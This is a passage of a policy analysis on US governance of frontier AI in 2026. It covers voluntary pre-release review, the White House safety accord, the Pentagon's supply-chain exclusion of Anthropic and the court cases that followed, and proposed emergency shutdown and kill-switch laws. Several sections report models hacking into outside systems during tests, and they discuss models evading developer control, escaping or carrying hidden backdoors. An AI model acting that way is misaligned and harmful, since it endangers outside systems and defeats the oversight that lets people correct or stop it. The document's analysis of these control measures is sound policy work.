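The framework is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many models have since gone through review or how many the government has asked a company to delay. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September, but the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) attributes the halt to the company's own safety concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model at all.

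### Whether this is licensing in practice

Critics called the GPT-5.6 process an informal licensing regime. They can point out that a company showed its product to officials, waited, and launched after hearing that they were satisfied. They can also argue that the company might have faced restrictions if it hadn't waited. Two weeks before the limited release, the Commerce Department had used an export order to drive Anthropic's models offline, and the head of BIS later warned that other developers could face restrictions if they bypassed the voluntary process. The government is also a large customer, and a company that refuses to cooperate may fear losing that business. Three days after the AI order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

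The administration responds that developers remain free to decline. The order supports this, since it describes the framework as voluntary and sets no penalty for staying out. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concludes that the administration wants to see what advanced models can do without having to approve them.

The order does not explicitly prohibit licensing, although the same article describes it as doing so. The relevant clause provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It doesn't remove any such power that an agency may have under another law, and a later section expressly preserves agencies' existing authority. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. Anthropic therefore couldn't have relied on the clause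 to resist the export letter that arrived ten days later.

The companies arguably cooperated willingly. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to government testing before any of these threats existed, and OpenAI was working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's models went offline. This is good evidence that developers will voluntarily share a model with the government, but weaker evidence that they will voluntarily delay a launch, which is a much bigger sacrifice.

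Developers also had reasons to like the order. It gave the government a third of the time that the draft had proposed and contained no licensing requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies that take part may get closer cooperation on security from defence and civilian agencies. A company would also much rather hear about a flaw before release than lose its model three days after launch, as Anthropic did.

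Taking part in voluntary review doesn't protect a developer from the export power. The government tested Fable 5 before its launch and raised no objection, but the Commerce Department still sent its letter. A licence would normally give its holder some assurance that officials won't reverse their position within a week.

### If a company said no

A developer that declined the review would break no federal law. The government's options would then depend on how the developer released its model.

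| What the developer does after declining | Its legal position |
|---|---|
| Keeps training the model and uses it in-house | Lawful, though state reporting duties still apply |
| Launches it online for Americans only | Lawful, if it can check its users' nationalities |
| Launches it online worldwide | Lawful until BIS sends a letter, which could come the same day |
| Publishes the weights | Lawful, and export rules generally exclude published technology |
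| Tries to keep its federal customers | Agencies may be free to buy from a competitor |

If BIS did send a letter, the developer could argue in court that letting foreigners use a model online is not an export. That argument is fairly strong, but the developer would have to stop serving foreign customers while it waited for a ruling, or stop serving all customers if it couldn't tell which ones were foreign.

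The review therefore works much like a licence for a company such as OpenAI, which has users all over the world. The administration is right that no statute makes it one, but a company with that much to lose can't treat the request as optional. The review is much closer to voluntary for a developer that sells only to Americans and has no federal contracts. The government has the least leverage over a company that intends to publish its weights, although that is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

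In one respect the arrangement is worse for developers than a licensing law, which could include criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. A company that feels it must wait for the government's approval today has none of these, at least in public.

### The White House accord of September 2026

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Trump responded on 29 September with another voluntary measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI). He signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

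Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Amazon's warning to the White House had set off the export order against Anthropic.

The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

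- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
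- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

These commitments cover more than the June order. They begin during training, so they apply even to a model that the company never releases, and they include biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. The board committee also addresses a weakness of internal safety teams, which are little use if executives can ignore them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Directors who hear directly from the safety team and the auditor would at least know about such warnings.

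None of the accord's four commitments gives an official a copy of the audit or the power to act on a bad one, so the information stays inside the company. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no legal requirement or penalty. He also talked about a board of about ten people to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

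The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much they had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start" and said discussions about how to deal with the risks were continuing. Alex Pascal, an outside critic who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had previously promised to do it.

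The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then published a timetable, which Stan (2026) reproduces in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
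| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor has found anything, because there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The last commitment is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

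Illinois law will require yearly independent audits, but only from 2028, so auditors hired under the accord could start at least a year earlier. California law could also give the accord's promises some legal force before 2028. If a large developer includes them in the safety framework that California requires it to publish, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty when the company breaks them. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer to leave them out.

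## Government purchasing and exclusion from supply chains

The US government is also a customer of the leading American developers, which lets it put pressure on them in two ways. It can set terms that a company must accept before selling to the government, and it can exclude a company from its supply chain, which also stops contractors from using that company's products in government work. The Pentagon did both to Anthropic in early 2026, and the two sides were still in court that autumn.

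### Terms for selling to the government

Agencies can add a condition to a contract without a new law. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how a president's order becomes a contract term. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues a memorandum on how to apply the order, and agencies then write matching clauses.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget turned this into "Unbiased AI Principles", and the Department of Energy wrote a clause for its contracts. The department treats compliance as "material" to whether a company wins a contract and gets paid. A contractor that knowingly makes a false statement on a material point can owe triple damages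 under the False Claims Act. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level, so it can apply to a developer that has no contract with the department.

| Rule | What a company must disclose, permit or change | When |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum on buying AI, April 2025 | Keep non-public government data out of the training of commercial models, unless the agency agrees | Contracts put out to bid from about October 2025 |
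| OMB memorandum on unbiased AI, December 2025 | Disclose its acceptable-use policy and basic documentation of the model, and give users a way to report bad answers | Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Permit "any lawful use" | Officials had 180 days to put the term into contracts for AI services |
| Energy Department clause, 2026 | Follow the neutrality principles and pass them on to subcontractors | On signing a contract that contains the clause |
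| National security memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | Avoid a pattern of conduct that conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies | At any time, since defence and intelligence agencies must end such contracts where the law allows |

These terms mostly concern political neutrality, data and the government's freedom to use what it buys, so a developer could meet all of them with a model that was dangerously good at hacking.

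Agencies could add safety conditions in the same way. For instance, they might give a bidder extra credit for submitting its models to the government's voluntary pre-release review. Tillipman warns that such advantages often become requirements. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as OMB guidance, became a practical necessity for anyone selling to agencies, and later became law. A company can challenge the published terms of a contract, but would find it much harder to challenge a classified test that influenced the award.

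### From contract talks to a ban

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms applied, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

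That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

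Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. It was the first American company to receive the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

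The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. Under both, Hegseth had to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The 2018 act also requires notice and a chance to respond before the decision, except in urgent cases, and Hegseth relied on that exception. Anthropic told the appeals court that it did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, 16 days after its date.

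Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement went much further than the formal designations. In a March ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that Trump's order would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Under Hegseth's announcement, a company with a Claude-powered customer service chatbot could not be a defence contractor. By contrast, government lawyers told the court that the section 3252 designation let contractors keep using Claude in work for customers other than the Pentagon. Under a general licence, they could even use it to write software for a Pentagon national security system, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

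| Measure | What it forbids | Last reported position, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Any use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies, after a phase-out of up to six months | The California court has blocked it |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Any business between Anthropic and companies that work with the military | The California court has set it aside |
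| Designation under section 3252 | Supply of Anthropic's products, directly or through a contractor, for national security systems | The California court has set it aside |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | Use of Claude by the Pentagon, and by contractors in their work for it | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

### The two sides' arguments

The Pentagon says that the military, not a supplier, must control the tools it fights with. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. In a memorandum supporting the designation, Michael described Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden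 biases or backdoors. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer told the court Anthropic might go beyond objecting to the Pentagon's actions and "manipulate the software".

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The institute does not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. It adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public.

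Anthropic says it accepts the military's authority and has never objected to a particular operation. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in domestic surveillance. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company submitted evidence that it can't see, alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems, and the government did not rebut it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new version before approving it.

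Anthropic argues that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly, and some of the government's behaviour supports this. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would be strange if he suspected the company of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

During the litigation, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and said that Anthropic's real-time access was not its true concern. Its remaining technical concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version in a way that testing would miss. That is possible, but it could happen with any developer that had fallen out with the Pentagon. The better argument is that a military can reasonably refuse to build its operations around a product whose supplier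 limits how its forces may fight. The Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from another supplier, without restricting what its contractors bought.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) can review an exclusion under section 4713. It challenged the other measures in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended them on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for the company on nearly every claim.

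Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. The designation also failed because Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. Section 3252 also did not let Hegseth order contractors to stop unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating the contract. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

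In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, it reasoned that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company weighed less than the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The Pentagon was also unsure whether Claude would work as needed in an overseas operation. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

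Part of the disagreement arises because section 3252 requires an adversary, while section 4713 can apply to anybody. The majority also read section 4713's verbs broadly, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. To "manipulate" a product could simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" could mean to decline to grant something. Anthropic's conduct could therefore make the company a risk, whatever its reasons.

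Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress aimed the act at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Her reading seems more natural, because "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could exclude a supplier for openly enforcing an ordinary limit in a software licence.

On largely the same events, Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism drove the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found that the contract refusal did. The statutes don't account for this disagreement about free speech.

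On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, saying the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was also still open in October. Congress could settle the question for future cases through a defence bill, which in July contained language that would bar officials from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*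 (2026).

### How much the pressure costs a developer

A large developer could afford to lose the Pentagon's direct business. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, which is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The federal government's total share of revenue would be higher, because agencies also use Claude through cloud companies and contractors.

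Losing the contractors would cost Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon agreement. The company told the California court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic made this forecast to win a court order, though the government did not rebut it. The forecast also assumed that Hegseth's wider boycott would take effect. The surviving exclusion covers only work for the Pentagon, so it should cost Anthropic much less.

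Customers reacted before they knew what the ban covered. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

OpenAI signed its own contract for classified Pentagon systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a critic of the administration, says OpenAI "took note" of Anthropic's treatment. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to take a contract its rival had just lost.

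The threat of exclusion is weaker when the government badly wants a developer's next model. Anthropic did not give in, and by mid-April White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using it.

### Earlier for officials than for the public

An agency can refuse to use a model until the developer meets its terms, but it can't use its purchasing power to hold back a public launch. The developer can release the model to everyone else while the agency is still testing it, or give up the government sale. Excluding a developer from government supply chains doesn't prevent a public launch either. Under the section 4713 exclusion, Anthropic can still train new models, use them internally and sell them to the public.

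Developers can also make a separate version of a model for the government, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to arrange access that suited its work.

Purchasing rules sometimes change the products sold to the public. Federal law requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and Tillipman notes that many suppliers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain two versions. Agencies could have a similar effect on AI if they bought only from developers that had their models tested before release. Companies that valued the sales would probably let officials test their models earlier, but they could still release them without that testing.

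Officials can also use purchasing power to loosen safeguards. Federal security rules have made suppliers protect their systems better, but the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints". The essay *When the Court Said Orwellian* quotes the strategy as also stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Before its talks with the Pentagon failed, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models.

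Those restrictions were contract terms, so removing them did not change the model. The D.C. Circuit's decision may also affect training, because the majority counted restrictions built into Claude as evidence of risk. Claude's built-in restrictions include refusing to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Pentagon hasn't asked for help with those, but a developer that wants the Pentagon's business now has a reason to train fewer refusals into the models it supplies. If the developer then decided that maintaining one version was cheaper than maintaining two, the public would get the model with fewer refusals too.

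## Emergency powers and proposed shutdown orders

No current federal statute expressly lets a US president order a company to stop training or using an AI model. If testers told the White House that a US developer's model could shut down hospital networks, the president could ask the company to stop, or have the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access, as it did in June. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the department reserved the right, in the letter ending the June controls, to restore them if Anthropic breaks its commitments, and set no criteria for doing so. Beyond these options, the president would have to rely on emergency economic powers meant for wars, sanctions and foreign equipment.

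### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president authority over private companies for national defence, a condition that is easy to meet. Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* that President Trump used the Act in October 2026 to boost oil production after determining that energy shortfalls put national defence at risk. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under both parties, and that definition would surely cover a model that can attack hospitals.

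The Defense Production Act's best-known tool is the priority-rated order, which a company must fill ahead of its other customers' orders. Officials could use one to make a developer supply a model to the military, or to make a cloud company rent its chips to a government laboratory. But rated orders compel companies to provide goods or services, so they are poorly suited to a president who wants to restrict a dangerous model.

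The power to allocate materials, services and facilities comes closer to authorising a shutdown. Commerce Department regulations let officials direct a company to stop or reduce production. In theory, they could also order a cloud company to move 100,000 chips from a training run to defence work. But allocation is meant for things in short supply. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. A chatbot that anyone can use online isn't scarce, so its developer would have a strong case against an allocation order whose real purpose was to shut it down.

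The Act also once let presidents requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Officials can't use the Act to seize model weights.

Another president could also revive the 2023 reporting duty, which rested on the Act's power to gather information. A developer might object that Congress meant that power for surveys of industrial capacity, not for continuing reports on what a model can do. Even if the government won that argument, the power would not authorize it to act on the reports.

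In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the only publicly known threat to use the Act's ordering power on a frontier developer. He wanted to get Claude without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, not to stop a model. His legal position was uncertain. Commerce's rules generally let a supplier reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its usual terms. Anthropic could have cited both grounds, since its terms for the Pentagon had always contained those two limits. The government could have replied that Commerce can override such rejections. Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead, so no court has ruled on these arguments.

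Most of the Defense Production Act, including rated orders and information gathering, will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Recent renewals have been short. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January to September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending measure, set the December date. Trump signed that measure in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a separate bill that would add five years, but Congress has let the Act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, though existing ones continue, according to the law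 firm Haynes Boone.

### Sanctions and foreign-adversary rules

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. The Treasury already uses this power to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, as the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order notes. A president could therefore try to stop a developer from serving customers in a named country.

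IEEPA is much less useful against a danger that originates in San Francisco, because the threat doesn't obviously come from abroad and many of the model's users are Americans dealing with an American company. The statute also bars controls on "informational materials", an exemption that Legion LegalTech has already invoked for Fable's answers in its lawsuit. The government could reasonably reply that the exemption covers preexisting materials, as the Harvard Law Review essay describes it, whereas a chatbot writes its answer only after the customer asks. Still, the essay concludes that IEEPA would have given the June order even weaker support than the export rules did.

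The rules on communications technology come from Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued under IEEPA in 2019. They let the Commerce Department block technology that foreign adversaries supply to the United States if it poses an undue risk. The department used them in 2024 to ban sales of software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and could probably act against DeepSeek's online service in a similar way. But the rules require a link to a foreign adversary, so they don't cover a model that an American company trains in the United States for its own engineers to use, however dangerous it is.

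### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give officials better warning of a dangerous model and an explicit power to stop it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026.

The warnings would come from developers and outside verifiers. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California leaves to the companies. The Under Secretary would also license the verifiers that assess very large developers. A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk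 would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The power would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. There must be a foreseeable and material risk of harm at the level set in California's law (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control.

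The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to. On a natural reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be months away. Under that reading, the Secretary could act during training, before anyone had connected the model to the internet, but a careless or hostile Secretary could also act on weak grounds.

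Orders would come in two stages. The first, a provisional order, would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger left no time. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, for example, the developer could ask for a hearing until 11 March. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, by 10 April at the latest, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The order would lapse after 45 days, on 15 April, or possibly sooner if the developer asked for its hearing early. The Secretary couldn't simply issue another order on the same facts.

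To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, with a written finding and reasons, before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

No court could suspend a provisional order before a final order replaced it, although courts could hear claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the provisional order was lawful. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but suing would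 not suspend the order.

The bill deals well with some obvious ways around an order. An order would automatically cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't distil a suspended model into a new one and carry on. But the section on evidence gives the department an odd incentive not to publish methods for technical assessments, because the Secretary must prepare an assessment before a final order only if the department has published such methods.

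The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not send another letter like June's on that ground. If they gave a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would use the model, a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their motive.

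LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### A kill switch, or a judge's permission

The day after the FRONTIER Act's final draft, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give a similar power to a different department. In October, Politico published a third proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

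| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| What triggers an order | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
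| What an order can stop | Development, deployment or internal use | The running of a covered system, in part or entirely | A model's release or use |
| Position in late 2026 | In a House committee | Introduced on 23 July | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the only one of the three built around a duty to keep an off switch. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), covered developers would have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems. The government's response would range from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, depending on how serious the incident was. Developers would also have to preserve records so investigators could find out what went wrong.

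The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide in later rules which companies, models and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. It is also unclear how far the power would extend to models a company hasn't released. Lieu's announcement refers to incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, but it also cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the bill, and one of the models involved in that breach was unreleased.

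Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The harm at issue would have to reach the same level as in the FRONTIER Act and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it.

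The draft surprised safety advocates partly because Anthropic's June framework, according to Quartz (2026), had called on Congress to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft put those ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough", but his promise does not cover the court requirement.

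Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. That seems right, but it doesn't make the court requirement foolish. Anthropic had lost two models to a letter that gave no reasons, and an independent judge is the usual protection against that. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day when the danger is plain. But Commerce would first have to present a detailed technical case, and the details are what officials are most likely to lack in the first days.

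### How much to trust an official with the switch

Officials need to act fast when a model is already attacking outside computers or a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because a week of court filings could be too long. The June order shows that a government can get a hosted model offline in an evening.

The government has also given people reason not to trust it with the power to act that quickly. Judge Rita Lin found that officials retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported the company in court, agrees. A Secretary with the FRONTIER power could suspend a critic's best model for 45 days, a long time in an industry where companies release new models every few months. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish orders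 that aren't final. The official who hears the developer's objections could be the Secretary's appointee.

A developer might struggle to get a retaliation claim before a judge during those 45 days. The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the emergency power and the Secretary's authority, but it is unclear whether it covers a challenge to the motive behind a particular order. Letting the Secretary act immediately and a judge review the order within a few days would keep most of the speed and remove much of this danger.

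In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado proposes more safeguards: written notice, time to repair the fault and a route of appeal. Before restricting an American company's closed model, officials would also have to show that open or foreign models don't already have the same capability. That test would have helped Anthropic in June, when it said weaker models could find the same flaws. It makes less sense for a model that is escaping its developer's control, because such a model is dangerous whether or not others have the same capability.

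British ministers already hold a broader emergency power than any in these bills. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations when existing law may not be enough to deal with an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or with war or terrorism that threatens national security. The regulations can ban activities and requisition property. They lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of receiving them, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use this power even in the COVID-19 pandemic, so it would be unlikely to use it against a model that had not yet hurt anyone. Ministers can more easily use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to block a deal that gives somebody control of a sensitive company or asset, but that power doesn't cover a developer training its own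 model. Neither law would let ministers shut down a model running on a server in the United States.

### Carrying out the order

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can usually obey a shutdown order within hours, but doing so cuts off everyone using the model. Maldonado notes that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it went offline. If a hospital depends on a model to schedule operations or read scans, a sudden shutdown may itself hurt people.

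An order under the FRONTIER Act could restrict particular users or purposes. The Secretary might let hospitals keep using the model while cutting off everyone else, or suspend its use for writing code. The Kill Switch Act's slower steps have a similar aim. Both Acts assume that the developer can tell its users apart, but in June Anthropic couldn't distinguish its users by nationality. Requiring developers to build such controls in advance may be as useful as the power to give the order.

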